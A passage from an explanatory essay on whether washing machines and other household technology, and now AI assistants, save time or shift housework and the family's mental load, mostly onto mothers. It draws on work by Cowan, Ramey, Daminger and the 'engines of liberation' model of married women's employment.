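To tell whether ease or fear of germs did more to raise standards, we would need to know how often families with and without washing machines changed their sheets. If ease was the main cause, standards should have risen mostly among families with machines, whereas fear of germs should have raised them in both groups. The early diaries can't settle the question because they recorded hours instead. Women with and without electricity and plumbing spent similar hours on housework, but we would expect this if the better-equipped women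 produced more in the same time, or if both groups had become equally worried about germs.

### How much extra output cancels the saving

Suppose a task takes t hours per unit and a family produces q units, so that it spends T = t × q hours in total. If the family produces more when the task gets quicker, we can write

q = k × t⁻ᵉ

where k is a constant and e is an elasticity, meaning that a 1% fall in t raises output by about e%. Multiplying both sides by t gives

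T = k × t¹⁻ᵉ

If e is below 1, a quicker method reduces total time. At exactly 1 it leaves total time unchanged, and above 1 the family ends up spending longer on the task than before. For the 83% cut in washing time per load in the Rural Electrification test, the effect on a family's week would depend on e:

| Elasticity e | Loads washed | Total washing time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | Down 83% |
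| 0.5 | 2.4 times as many | Down 59% |
| 1 | 5.9 times as many | No change |
| 1.25 | 9.1 times as many | Up 56% |

Cowan's laundry figures imply a value of e close to 1. Weekly laundry time rose 7%, from 5.8 to 6.2 hours, while output rose tenfold. The time per pound therefore fell to about 0.107 of its earlier level, so e = ln(10) ÷ ln(1/0.107), or about 1.03.

This is only an illustration, because the hours are for 1925 and 1964, while the tenfold increase is for the 1980s. Housewives had probably cut their laundry time by then. If they spent four hours a week on it, e would be 0.86.

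Incomes also rose, and richer families buy more clothes with or without a machine. If higher incomes alone would have doubled the amount of laundry, quicker washing would account for only the remaining fivefold increase, and e would be about 0.72. Finally, many families in 1925 paid a laundress or a commercial laundry. When they bought a machine and began washing at home, the housewife's output rose even if the family's clothes were no cleaner.

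The result of 1.03 is also less informative than it seems, because the formula gives a number near 1 whenever output rises a lot and total hours hardly change. If output had risen fivefold instead of tenfold, e would still have been 1.04. The calculation is more useful for showing how large a response it takes to cancel a saving. After an 83% cut in the time per task, a family has to do almost six times as much before its total hours return to their original level.

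### Ramey's model of home and market hours

Ramey asks a related question, which is whether cheaper appliances lead people to do more paid work relative to housework. In her model, a household has one unit of time, which it divides between M hours of market work, H hours of housework and L hours of leisure. It enjoys goods it buys, C, goods it makes at home, Z, and leisure, according to

U = a ln C + b ln Z + (1 − a − b) ln L

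It makes the home goods with machines, K, and its own hours:

Zʳ = θKʳ + (1 − θ)Hʳ

Here θ sets how important machines are, and r, which is below 1, sets how easily they replace hours. The household pays for its goods and machines out of its wages, so C + pK = wM, where p is the cost of renting a machine and w is the hourly wage.

The key quantity is s = 1/(1 − r), the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of machines, the household uses about s% more machines per hour of housework. A machine that runs unattended can replace much more labour than an early vacuum cleaner, which someone had to push the whole time.

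Solving the household's problem gives the ratio of market hours to home hours:

M/H = a/b + (1 + a/b) × pK/(wH)

The last fraction is what the household spends on machines, divided by what its housework hours would earn at the market wage. Suppose the price of machines halves. If s is greater than 1, the household more than doubles its machines per hour of housework, so the fraction rises and market hours rise relative to housework hours. If s equals 1, it exactly doubles them and both ratios stay the same. If s is less than 1, it less than doubles them and both ratios fall.

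To estimate s, Ramey compared household machinery per hour of home production with the ratio of wages to appliance prices over the twentieth century. A simple regression gave an estimate of about 0.8. At that value, halving the price of machines would lead a household to use 74% more of them per hour of housework, while the fraction in the formula would fall by 13%. She also compared the price ratio directly with the ratio of market to home hours and found almost no relationship (a coefficient of −0.051).

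Ramey calls the first regression suggestive. Wages, machines and many other things grew over the same century, and two series that both trend upwards can appear closely related even if neither affects the other. She could not rule this out statistically. Still, both results are far from what we would expect if cheap appliances had greatly reduced the time people spent on housework.

The model also assumes much of the appetite for home output that Cowan described. With this utility function, a household always devotes the same share of its resources, counting its time at the market wage, to things it makes at home. When those things take fewer resources to make, it makes more of them instead of shifting resources elsewhere. The model can show that unchanged hours are consistent with ordinary economic behaviour, but we need outside evidence to know whether people wanted that much clean laundry.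 Ramey infers that home output must have risen considerably, since hours barely changed while machinery increased so much. She adds that the rise may have been smaller than the model implies, because households shrank and looking after twice as many people takes less than twice the work.

### Leisure and errands after ChatGPT

The best test of this pattern for AI so far is a browsing study that Blank and colleagues published in March 2026. They had records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households and based their main estimates on 42,886 of those households. They used a language model to sort 160,000 websites into productive, leisure and mixed uses. Productive sites included search engines, shops, schools and job boards. Facebook and games counted as leisure, and YouTube as mixed. Time on ChatGPT counted as productive.

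They then compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024. A simple comparison of households that adopted ChatGPT with similar ones that did not gives a very different result from the instrumental-variable method, which uses only the part of adoption that 2021 browsing habits predict:

| Browsing on home computers | Simple comparison | Instrumental variable |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | Up 66% | 3.5 times as much |
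| Leisure sites | Up 48% | 4.5 times as much |
| Productive sites | Up 71% | Up 1% |

In the simple comparison, adopters did more of everything, and productive browsing grew most. Blank and colleagues rightly distrust this comparison, because someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also spend longer on job sites, without ChatGPT causing the extra searching. With their preferred method, which removes this kind of bias if its assumptions hold, productive time hardly changes.

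Their explanation is that ChatGPT made errands quicker and people spent the time they saved on leisure. But if people had only moved time from errands to games, productive browsing would have fallen. Instead, total browsing rose, so the additional leisure browsing must have come from time that people had not been spending on their home computers. They might have watched less television, used their phones less, slept less or done less housework, but the records don't show which.

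Blank and colleagues also argue more indirectly that ChatGPT saved time. They used rainfall to see how people browse when they spend longer online for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. When rain raised total browsing by 1%, leisure browsing rose by about 1.37% and productive browsing by 0.93%. By that pattern, households whose leisure browsing had grown 4.5 times should have nearly tripled their productive browsing. Because productive browsing stayed flat, they conclude that people were finishing their tasks faster, and they estimate the efficiency gain at 76% to 176%.

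That range depends heavily on assumptions about people's preferences and about how much ChatGPT also improves leisure. Across the combinations in the paper's table, it runs from 1% to 176%. These figures are "scaled" gains, which are the efficiency gains raised to a power below 1. Undoing the scaling would make productive browsing more than 20 times as efficient in every case in the table. That is hard to believe for all shopping, schoolwork and job hunting together, although some single searches may have become that much quicker.

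The instrumental-variable estimates are probably too large. Households with one standard deviation more exposure to ChatGPT did about 4% more leisure browsing. The method attributes the whole 4% to the extra 2.5% of households that adopted it, which produces a huge effect per adopter. Among low-income households, the estimate implies that adopters' leisure browsing grew about ninetyfold. If 2021 habits raised later leisure browsing even slightly other than through ChatGPT adoption, the method would magnify the error about fiftyfold. However, more exposed households did not show a different trend in the year before ChatGPT appeared, which supports the estimates.

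The finding that productive time did not change is also imprecise. The margin of error runs from a fall of more than half to more than a doubling. If the central estimate is right and ChatGPT made tasks quicker, households must have completed more tasks in the same time. That would match the laundry story, with e close to 1. But the study measured time, not completed tasks, and unchanged time is equally consistent with ChatGPT not making tasks any quicker.

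Because the data cover only home computers, some of the apparent changes may come from people switching devices. Someone who starts ordering groceries on a phone will seem to spend less time on errands, and someone who switches from television to streaming on a laptop will seem to spend more time on leisure. The records also identify computers rather than people, so a parent could have saved the time while a teenager played the extra games.

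Much of the productive activity was not housework. In the half-hours when people used ChatGPT, they were unusually likely to visit Google, the school platform Canvas, the design site Canva and the writing tool QuillBot. They spent less of that time on Amazon and eBay than similar non-users did. The study is better evidence about homework and research than about running a household.

Workplace research is mixed on what people do with the time AI saves them. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Blank et al., 2026) reports a survey in which the time savings raised leisure during working hours by 1.3 percentage points of users' time at work. But it also cites a 2025 study by Wei Jiang and others, which found that workers in jobs more exposed to AI worked longer hours. Employees may be less free than parents to keep the time they save, because an employer can give them more work.

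### Whether AI has raised expectations at home

So far, no direct evidence has emerged that AI has raised what people expect of parents or households. A study testing this would need to measure output, such as how many activities parents arrange, how elaborate birthday parties are or how quickly schools expect replies, and compare it before and after families start using an assistant.

In interviews for *Division of Labor and Collaboration Between Parents in Family Education* (2026), some parents said they wanted AI to summarise the time and mental effort each parent put into a child's education, and to suggest when one should take over from the other. They also hoped for relief from pressure and anxiety. These are hopes for future tools, so they cannot show whether standards will rise. A weekly summary of each parent's effort might help a couple share the work, but it could also become a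 standard they feel they have to meet.

The marketing resembles the appliance era more closely. Axios reports that AI makers are offering overwhelmed mothers a personal or executive assistant for free or for much less than a human one costs. If families use them, more could organise their lives the way only households with staff do now. Like clean sheets in 1950, that could improve their lives without giving them any extra time.

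Expectations can also come from outside the family. Cowan describes in Invention & Technology how grocers, bakers and doctors stopped coming to the house once enough housewives had cars. One time-use expert estimated that by 1974 women were spending about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, up from less than two hours in the 1920s. Schools, insurers and government offices could similarly start sending longer forms or more messages if they assume every parent has AI to help answer them.

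### When a saving lasts

Output stops growing when people have enough of it. A family that wears clean clothes every day has little reason to wash them twice as often. This may be one reason American laundry time finally fell after 1965, although easy-care fabrics arrived in the same years. Many tasks that an AI assistant can handle have a similar limit. A household files one tax return a year and renews each passport once a decade, however easy the forms become.

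Similarly, if an agent cut the time for a weekly grocery order from 30 minutes to 3, the family would have to place ten orders a week to use up all the time saved. The family might ask for more varied meals, which someone would have to cook, but ordering would almost certainly take less time than before.

The limit is harder to find when people compare themselves with others. If every applicant uses AI to polish a college essay, a polished essay no longer stands out, and families may use the time they saved to work on another draft. Researching a purchase or planning a holiday can also go on almost indefinitely, since there is always another option to compare. For tasks like these, e could easily be 1 or more.

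People are most likely to keep the time they save when a task disappears altogether, as carrying water did once houses had taps and much home nursing did after vaccines. An agent that pays a routine bill correctly every month, with nobody checking it, would also remove the task. If someone still has to read each bill and approve the payment, the task is only shorter, and people can fill the time they save with more accounts, subscriptions and bookings that also need approval.

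## Who ends up doing the work

Household machines also changed who did the housework. In the United States, housewives took over jobs that families had paid servants, laundries and delivery drivers to do. Cowan argues that husbands and children lost their chores while mothers kept theirs. AI assistants could move work between people in similar ways. They also turn some tasks into supervision, and surveys suggest that planning and overseeing the household is the work mothers are least able to hand over.

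### Servants, laundries and deliveries

Ramey estimates that servants worked an average of 8 hours a week per American household in 1900 and 1 hour by 1950. Even in 1900, few households had a full-time servant. Cowan, in Invention & Technology, reports about 99 servants per thousand people in 1900 and 58 in 1920, but the 1920 figure matches the article's own counts only if it means per thousand households. In the 1920s, new immigration laws cut off the largest source of servants.

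In 1918 General Electric advertised its vacuum cleaner as better than a maid, because it would not quit, get drunk or ask for higher wages. Ramey quotes two better-off wives who told the Lynds in the 1920s, "My labor-saving devices just about offset my lack of a maid." Ramey therefore thinks appliances may have mainly replaced servants' hours, which would help explain why housewives' own hours barely changed.

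This explanation fits prosperous families in towns best. Most rural households had no hired help to lose, yet farm housewives in the 1920s worked about as long as housewives did in 1965. For rural households, extra washing, shopping and care probably mattered more than the loss of servants.

Laundry moved into the home too. Many families had paid a laundress, including some very poor families in which the mother was disabled or worked full-time. Others used steam laundries, which operated in virtually every city neighbourhood by the 1920s. Electric washers replaced these services, and 52% of American households owned a washer or could use one in their building by 1941. Cowan attributes the switch to cost. Families paid a laundry repeatedly, but they paid for a machine once and paid the housewife nothing. The machine also made the work light enough for her to take on.

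Cars also shifted the work of deliveries onto families. In Muncie, Indiana, the town the Lynds called Middletown, only about 125 families owned a horse and buggy in the 1890s. By 1923 the town had 6,222 cars. Once customers could drive, shops began to stop delivering, particularly during the Depression, and doctors found they earned more by seeing patients in their offices. A family without a car had to find its own way to the shop or the doctor, even though it had gained nothing from the new technology.

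### Tutoring, paperwork and medical questions

AI assistants make specialist work easier for an amateur, and nobody pays the parent who does it. The same two conditions brought laundry into the home. With an assistant, a parent can explain fractions to a child, draft an appeal to an insurer or make sense of a blood test without hiring anyone.

There is little sign yet that families are giving up paid help on a large scale. In the Census Bureau survey of June 2025, only 4.5% of American adults reported using AI instead of hiring a person. Many people who ask chatbots for medical advice may be asking questions they would once have typed into a search engine.

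An AI tutor's effect on parents depends on what the family had before. If the family could never afford a tutor, the AI provides something new. If the family replaces a human tutor with an AI one, it would save money and the child might learn just as much, but a parent may have to take over part of the tutor's job, such as choosing the exercises, keeping the child at the desk and noticing when an explanation has not worked.

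Medical equipment is a closer precedent than laundry. *The Domestic Operating System* (Frampton, Gould and Cox, 2026) cites a history by Hester and Srnicek describing how home medical technologies moved clinical tasks to unpaid relatives, who had to adapt their homes and routines to the treatment. Families may welcome that if it keeps someone out of hospital. But a clinic can count the nursing hours it saves much more easily than the hours a daughter spends providing care at home.

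Families could also lose services they still want, as they did when shops stopped delivering. If a bank or a clinic assumes that customers have assistants, it may employ fewer people to answer the phone. People who don't have an assistant, or don't trust one with medical records, would then have more to do.

### Men's and children's chores

Cowan argues in *More Work for Mother* that machines and factory goods removed the chores of men and children before those of women. *More work for Roomba?* (Coggins, 2022) explains her theory with its best-known example, the cast-iron stove. In the early nineteenth century, American men gathered and chopped wood and tended the fire, while women usually cooked a single-pot stew that needed only an occasional stir.

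Stoves replaced open hearths in the middle and later part of the century, and most of the labour they saved was the husband's. According to Coggins, they burned charcoal or gas, so men no longer had to collect fuel and could leave the kitchen altogether. Women could now roast meat, boil vegetables and bake a cake at the same time, but they had to stay near the stove to manage the different sources of heat, and their families came to expect more elaborate meals.

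With cars, mothers later took on some of the work of getting other people around. They drove children who had once walked to school and husbands who had once walked home. While writing her article, Cowan stopped five times to run errands by car, including two trips for a daughter's hockey practice and one to pick up her husband from the station.

Ramey's figures only partly test this argument. They show no long-term decline in children's housework. Eight studies spanning about 70 years from the 1920s put it at roughly 3 hours a week for younger schoolchildren and 5 or 6 for teenagers. But by the 1920s many families had already stopped chopping wood and carrying water. The figures also leave out children's farm chores, which Ramey counts as work outside the home.

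Mothers probably did lose help from older daughters, but to school rather than to machines. Early in the century, 30% of girls aged 14 to 17 were neither at school nor in the labour force. Ramey assumes they did 43 hours of housework a week, as much as childless women at home. The exact figure is a guess, but a mother whose 15-year-old daughter went to high school instead of staying at home would have noticed the loss of help.

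Men's housework clearly rose after the 1920s. Employed husbands did 2 or 3 hours a week in that decade, while employed men averaged 10 hours in 1965 and 16 in 2005. This rise accounts for most of the long increase in Ramey's series for men. It does not contradict Cowan's account of the nineteenth century, because Ramey had no data on men before the 1920s and used the same low figures for 1900, so she could not have detected an earlier fall. Her figures do rule out the idea that men never took on new chores after losing their old ones.

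Shorter working hours may explain part of the increase in men's housework. Between 1965 and 2005, employed men's paid work fell by 3.6 hours a week and their housework rose by 5. Opinions about what fathers should do also changed. Neither cause depends on a particular appliance, so it is hard to attribute the fairer division to machines.

The division of family work is still unequal. Pew Research Center's *How working parents divide family responsibilities* (2026) reports that among working parents in different-sex couples, 39% said the mother did more of the parenting, 19% said the father did, and 42% said they shared it about equally. For chores, the figures were 38%, 22% and 39%.

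### The four stages of planning

Questions about chores can miss the mental load. To study it, Daminger asked 70 college-educated parents from 35 couples to write down every decision they made over 24 hours, except those about work, and then interviewed them. In her Behavioral Scientist article, *How Couples Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters*, she divides this mental work into four stages: anticipating a need, identifying ways to meet it, choosing among them and monitoring the result.

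One mother, Chelsea, noticed that her toddler was waking earlier every morning. She asked other parents for advice, compared clocks that turn green when a child may get up, bought one, and watched to see whether he stayed in bed. The table shows her example at each stage, along with what an AI assistant could plausibly do.

| Stage | Chelsea's example | Who usually did it in the couples studied | What an assistant could do |
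|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating | Noticing the earlier waking | The woman | Spot needs that appear in emails or calendars |
| Identifying | Finding and comparing clocks | Often split or shared | Search and compare in seconds |
| Deciding | Choosing a model | Both partners | Recommend one, or buy it if allowed |
| Monitoring | Checking whether the clock worked | The woman | Send a reminder to check |

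In 26 of the 32 different-sex couples, the woman did more of this work overall. When couples chose a daycare centre, for instance, the mother nearly always started the search and drew up the shortlist, and the father then visited the finalists and helped choose. Daminger suggests that men may therefore share the power to decide without doing much of the preparation. Anticipation is also especially disruptive, because people can put off a discussion until the evening but can't choose when they remember that the child has outgrown a coat.

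A chatbot that answers questions is most useful for identifying options, a stage that couples already share more than anticipation or monitoring. It could save a mother a lot of searching and still leave her with those other two stages, which fall most heavily on women. An assistant with access to the family's messages could do more, since it might flag a school deadline before either parent noticed it, but it would miss what the messages don't mention, such as a child going quiet at dinner.

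Daminger studied a small number of couples, who were mostly white or Asian and well educated. A larger survey had similar results. The University of Bath's *Successful career women still shoulder the majority of the mental load* (2025) describes a study of 2,133 American parents with opposite-sex partners. Mothers reported being responsible for an average of 13.72 mental tasks, 67% more than the 8.2 fathers reported. The researchers write in The Conversation that mothers also did 85% more of the physical childcare and housework.

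Mothers who earned over $100,000 reported doing 17% less housework and 30% less childcare than lower-paid mothers, but just as much of the mental work. Employed fathers reported 29% less mental work than fathers without jobs. If a lack of time decided who did the mental work, employment should have reduced it for mothers too.

Once a couple has given a planning task to the woman, often without discussing it, she tends to keep it whatever her job or income. Researchers have called this "gendered cognitive stickiness". A well-paid mother can hire a cleaner, but she may still be the one who finds the cleaner, arranges the times and remembers to leave the key.

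The survey compares different parents at one time, so it can't show what would happen if a particular mother got a better job. It also relies on people's accounts of their own work. In another American survey, by Weeks (2025), mothers said they had primary responsibility for 71% of the cognitive work and fathers said they had it for 45%. Those shares add up to 116%, which is impossible if the households are comparable, so some parents probably overstated their share. Scaling both down to total 100% would still leave mothers with about 61%. Barigozzi, Biroli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Time*, also found an imbalance between women and men in Italy, using time diaries and questions about mental load.

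### Who runs the assistant

A family assistant needs someone to set it up, someone to tell it about the family and someone to check what it does. These could easily be different people.

Men seem more likely than women to set up smart devices at home. Indra Mckie, who interviewed 12 families with early home robots and smart speakers, cites a survey by the security company Kaspersky in which 72% of men and 47% of women said they set up their family's devices. One father in Mckie's study, whom she calls Hugo, saw that his wife looked stressed while cooking and installed a smart clock to run her timers, though she still did the cooking. He also disabled the light switches in favour of voice commands, and his children then struggled to turn on the lights.

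Someone also has to tell the assistant about the family. It can plan a week of dinners only if it has been told who has an allergy, who is out on Tuesday and what the children will refuse to eat. Frampton and colleagues argue that meal-planning and grocery apps often turn one person into a "keeper of context", even when the apps allow shared lists. Women did most of the anticipating and monitoring in the couples Daminger studied, so women will probably do much of this work too.

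Evidence about existing tools supports part of that argument. Frampton and colleagues surveyed 50 British adults about six kinds of family management, such as planning, remembering and setting shared values. People often described the work as a joint effort, but most of the tools they used were designed for one user. They had plenty of help with money from banking apps and spreadsheets, but the only tool they mentioned for special events such as Christmas and birthdays was a search engine.

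The tools also needed upkeep. One participant spent extra time entering figures into a budget, and another had to keep adjusting a calendar and ticking off notes. Still, some people enjoyed organising, and one called it a passion, so a tool that took over all the planning would not please everyone. We can learn little about AI agents from the survey, because participants mostly used calendars, notes and search engines. They included people living alone and couples without children, and the researchers did not observe how any household divided its work.

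Checking the assistant's work may be the hardest job to pass on, because the person who checks has to know what a correct result looks like. A father who has never booked the children's dental appointments may not notice that the assistant has chosen a day when one child has an exam. If the mother corrects the mistake, she learns to check next time, which gives the father even less reason to learn how.

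Even simple automation depends on somebody thinking to set it up. In The Persistent's *Alexa, How Do I Stop This Meltdown?*, a researcher on gender and families describes forgetting to book a son's 18-month check-up. A recurring reminder would have prevented this, but the researcher had not created one when the baby was born. An assistant with the usual check-up schedule could have created the reminder without being asked, which is an advantage over an ordinary calendar.

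### Whether women use AI less

Women were slower to take up ChatGPT, but that gap has narrowed or closed. Just after its release, 17.6% of active users had typically feminine first names, according to Axios. By June 2025 the share was 52.4%. But University of Georgia's *Momfluencers Are Pitching AI as a Better ‘Coparent’ Than Men* cites a 2025 study in which women were over 20% less likely than men to use generative AI in everyday life. The two findings may be compatible, since the first covers only ChatGPT in one month, while the second covers generative AI in general and may use older data.

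Men and women could use AI assistants in equal numbers without using them equally for family work. A father might use ChatGPT for computer code and a mother might use it for school forms, and each would count as one user. To learn how families divide the work, we need to know what people use the tools for.

Parenting apps are a useful comparison. *The Digital Second Shift* (Cai, Dong and Xie, 2025) analysed more than 6,000 observations of Chinese apps from January 2022 and July 2023. Women made up nearly two-thirds of the users of parenting apps, but less than half of the users of a typical non-parenting app. They made up more than 80% of users in several categories of apps for the earliest stages of childhood.

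The female share was higher in cities where women had more education and income, and lower in cities with more gender inequality. Beauty and shopping apps, which also attract many women, did not show this pattern. Cai and colleagues conclude that prosperous mothers choose intensive parenting and use apps to pursue it, and that traditional constraints on women are a less likely explanation.

Their data cannot settle that question, because they knew how many of an app's users were women and how its users were spread across cities, but not how many women used it in each city. They also counted anyone who opened an app for five seconds in a month as an active user. An educated mother may choose to research her child's development partly because people expect her, rather than her husband, to do it. The results do show that women's greater resources do not always lead to a more equal division of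 digital parenting, much as high earnings did not reduce the mental load of American mothers.

If AI assistants follow the same pattern as parenting apps, women will use them for family life more than men do, even where men use AI more at work. Mothers would then get most of the help and do most of the supervision.

### Less work or a fairer division

In *The Gendered Division of Household Labor and Emerging Technologies*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Altman and Humberd (2023) make the optimistic case that AI and driverless cars could narrow the gap between women and men because, unlike earlier machines, they can reduce the mental load. They also expect some of the benefit to reach people who don't use the technology. For example, a driverless car that took a teenager to hockey practice would free a parent from driving.

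That would reverse the change Cowan described, in which cars turned mothers into chauffeurs. But Altman and Humberd propose a framework and do not measure effects in any homes. They are more cautious about time in an interview for UMass Lowell's *Business Professors Elizabeth J. Altman, Beth Humberd Co-Author Brookings Institution Research Paper*, where they suggest that AI might reduce the mental load more than the inequality of hours.

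Slaughter and Patel Thompson (2024) give practical examples, such as an assistant that deciphers school emails and activity schedules or makes a packing list for a family trip. Patel Thompson has a commercial interest in such assistants. Ipsos' *How AI can (maybe?) make parenting roles more equal* describes her as the founder of Milo, a family assistant company backed by OpenAI. The examples are still realistic, and a parent who gets six school emails a day would probably be glad of the help.

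Some doubt that AI's help will change who is responsible. The New Yorker's *The A.I. Gender Gap Meets the Parenting Gender Gap* (2026) connects women's lower use of AI with their larger share of parenting. Drawing on the stickiness survey, it describes how couples often assign the thinking work to women by reflex. Axios raises the possibility that outsourcing this work to a bot will "let male partners off the hook". Sarah Dooley of AI-Empowered Mom is more cheerful, telling Axios that with AI "there are three of us to do things" in her household.

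The optimists and sceptics could both be right, because a mother's load can shrink without the division becoming fairer. Suppose an assistant took over a quarter of each parent's mental tasks in the stickiness survey. The mother's average would fall from 13.7 to 10.3 and the father's from 8.2 to about 6.2. She would have fewer tasks to think about, but still 67% more than he would. The division would become equal only if the assistant took over mostly her tasks or the father took on some of them.

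The design of the assistant could affect who does the work. Daminger, in *Labor and love*, expects AI to change some things but not everything, and mentions the "Manager/Helper dynamic", in which one partner oversees the household and the other helps. An assistant that waits for the mother's instructions becomes another helper for her to manage. One that reads the school's messages and sends half of the jobs directly to the father could weaken this dynamic, provided he does them without her reminding him.

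### Agents and robots that do the whole job

A washing machine washes clothes, but someone still has to collect, sort, fold and put them away. An agent that orders the groceries, or a robot that cleans the floor, seems as if it could do more of the job. If a machine did the whole job, no work would be left to shift to anyone.

Robot vacuums are the best test so far because they have been on sale since 2002 and work without anyone pushing them. Coggins reviewed studies of the Roomba, the best-known model. Owners had to clear away clothes and cables before it started and free it when it got stuck under a chair. They still had to vacuum by hand because it missed dust in corners and could not pick up heavier dirt. They did so less often, but in one 2007 study they often spent as much time on their floors as before.

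Many owners liked their Roomba anyway. Some named it, felt sorry for it when it got stuck and enjoyed watching it work. The studies of daily use date mainly from 2006 and 2007, and newer robots may need fewer rescues. The chore of tidying the floor first will probably last longer, because a robot vacuum cannot put toys away however well it navigates. Unless the children do it, this work could fall to the parent who already picks up after them.

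Software agents can also leave some of the work to people. Frampton and colleagues cite Hester and Srnicek's example of systems that track what a family has bought and reorder it. These systems make buying easier, but someone still has to decide what the family can afford and what it ought to eat. A family can let the agent handle everything when it buys toilet paper, because the decisions are trivial and a mistake does little harm, but a sensible parent will want to check an order for a child's medicine or a large payment.

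This is why forecasts about separate tasks are hard to turn into forecasts about families. *The future(s) of unpaid work* asked 65 AI experts how susceptible 17 kinds of domestic work were to automation, using a method adapted from Frey and Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that automation put about 47% of American jobs at risk. Judging tasks one at a time helps identify where machines could save labour, but not who will connect the tasks, for example by noticing that Thursday's school trip means packed lunches, clean sports clothes and an earlier start.

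Robots that can do general housework would be a bigger change than any assistant on a phone. In 2025 companies were competing to build humanoid robots that could cook dinner and fold laundry, and Elon Musk had announced plans for several thousand of Tesla's Optimus robots. The robots with a track record in ordinary homes, such as the Roomba, are much simpler, so we can't yet say how much work a humanoid robot would create for a family or how the family would divide it.

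If such robots became reliable and affordable, they could narrow the gap in physical work, where mothers now do far more than fathers. A robot that collected, washed and put away the laundry would remove hours of work that people still do despite having washing machines, though someone would still have to notice when clothes no longer fit.

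## Did appliances free women for paid work?

About 5% of married American women had paid jobs in 1900, and about half did by 1980. Appliances spread through American homes over the same years, and in a well-known economic model they account for more than half of the rise. Studies of actual households mostly point to a smaller effect, and some of their estimates may include the effects of other changes. Appliances probably made it easier for married women to keep jobs, but there is much less evidence that they were the main reason women took those jobs.

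### The "engines of liberation" model

In 1912 Thomas Edison predicted in *Good Housekeeping* that electricity would make the housewife "a domestic engineer" and free much of her energy for other fields. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) opens with this prediction, then tests whether a model of the American economy can reproduce the change in married women's employment between 1900 and 1980.

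Each household in the model is a couple. The husband always works full-time, and the wife either works full-time or has no job. She does all the housework, which takes 58 hours a week with the tools of 1900 and 18 with modern appliances. A couple must buy the whole set of appliances or none of it. The price falls by 8.3% a year, so richer couples buy first. Women's pay also rises from 48% to 59% of men's.

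The couple in the model has 224 waking hours a week between them, and a job takes 40. If only the husband works, they have 126 hours of leisure in 1900 and 166 with appliances. If the wife also took a job, they would lose almost a third of their leisure in 1900, but about a quarter with appliances. They value an hour of leisure more when they have less of it, so her wage is more likely to be worth the lost time once they have appliances.

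Better pay therefore has a larger effect in homes with appliances. The table shows the share of married women who work in the model's long run:

| Women's pay as a share of men's | Without modern appliances | With modern appliances |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0% | 22% |
| 50% | 0% | 31% |
| 55% | 10% | 42% |
| 60% | 10% | 52% |
| 65% | 20% | 61% |

Over the whole period, the model produces a rise of 51 percentage points. Appliances alone account for 28 of them and better pay alone for 10. The other 13 appear only when both change together.

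The model can't be used to test whether appliances saved time, because Greenwood and colleagues built it on the assumption that they saved 40 hours. Their housework figures come from Lebergott, and Ramey traced Lebergott's estimate of a collapse in housework to a mistake. If housework had fallen from 58 hours to the 43.5 that Ramey gives for married women without jobs in 1975, a job would still have taken 28% of the couple's leisure. The change since 1900 would be less than half as large as in the model.

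In a second version of the model, couples can buy any amount of equipment and wives can choose their hours. As in Ramey's model, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution between machines and hours of housework. Greenwood and colleagues prove that cheaper appliances reduce housework and increase paid work if this elasticity is above 1, and do the opposite if it is below 1. They use a value of about 1.5, between two published estimates of 1.23 and 2.45, and warn that both estimates come from short-run business cycles. Ramey's rough estimate of 0.8 for the whole century would reverse their result, and she found almost no link between appliance prices and the ratio of market to home hours. The model alone therefore can't show whether cheaper appliances increase or reduce paid work.

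Greenwood and colleagues accept that other things mattered, including jobs that required less physical strength and changing attitudes to working wives, but they argue that women could not have taken advantage of them while housework filled their week.

### Tests with censuses and prices

Comparing wives who own a washing machine with wives who don't is a poor test of whether the machine frees women for paid work, because a working wife can more easily afford one. Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer, in *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation*, tried to avoid this problem using the American censuses of 1960 and 1970. They predicted whether a married woman owned an appliance from how common it was among single women in her state. Single women's ownership should depend on factors such as local prices, but not on whether a particular married woman has a job.

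Lugauer, León and Coen-Pirani estimate that appliances account for about a third of the rise in married women's participation in the labour force, meaning the share who had a job or were looking for one. According to the University of Notre Dame, participation rose 10 points, from 33% to 43%, while ownership of washers, dryers and freezers rose from 11% to 28%. Appliances would therefore account for a little over 3 points. When the researchers published the study in *Labour Economics*, they wrote in the abstract that appliances had contributed but gave no share there.

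The method assumes that nothing else about a state affected both single women's appliance ownership and married women's jobs, but a growing local economy could easily have done so. Single women's labor force participation did not rise during the decade, so a general boom in women's jobs is a less likely explanation. But employers could have created more part-time jobs that suited mothers without changing how many single women worked.

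Cavalcanti and Tavares (2008), in *Assessing the "Engines of Liberation"*, compared countries instead. They measured the price of appliances relative to other consumer prices and found that women's participation rose more where appliances became cheaper. They attribute 10% to 15% of the rise in the United Kingdom between 1975 and 1999 to cheaper appliances. One working wife has little effect on the national price of washing machines, so this approach largely avoids the problem that working wives buy more appliances. However, countries where appliances became cheaper may also have changed in other ways that helped women find jobs.

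Appliance prices fell more suddenly in Peru, which had made few appliances of its own before it opened its economy to imports in the early 1990s. *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation* (Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez-Cabrera, 2026) finds that the import price of refrigerators and washing machines fell by about 70% relative to national income between 1994 and 2017. The share of households with a washing machine rose from 8% in 1993 to 30% in 2017. Women's labor force participation rose from 33% to 56%, while men's stayed near 90%.

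Medina and colleagues used a model to separate the effect of appliance prices from everything else that changed in Peru. In the model, falling prices raise women's participation by 2.2 percentage points, just under a tenth of the actual increase. The effect may be small partly because most Peruvian households still had no washing machine in 2017.

An earlier draft by Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez (2025) compared districts directly. A washing machine is of little use without electricity and running water, so cheaper imports should have helped most in districts that already had both. Over 24 years, women's participation rose about 17 points more in districts with full access in 1993 than in districts with none. The gap was about 20 points for married women and 7 for single women, although both groups acquired appliances at a similar rate. We would expect this pattern if the machines relieved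 wives of housework.

But men's participation also rose by about 8 points more in the well-served districts. Peruvian men did far less housework than women, and their use of time varied little with appliance ownership, so cheaper washing machines probably don't explain the men's increase. Those districts were probably gaining jobs for other reasons, which may also explain some of the women's increase.

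### Televisions in place of washing machines

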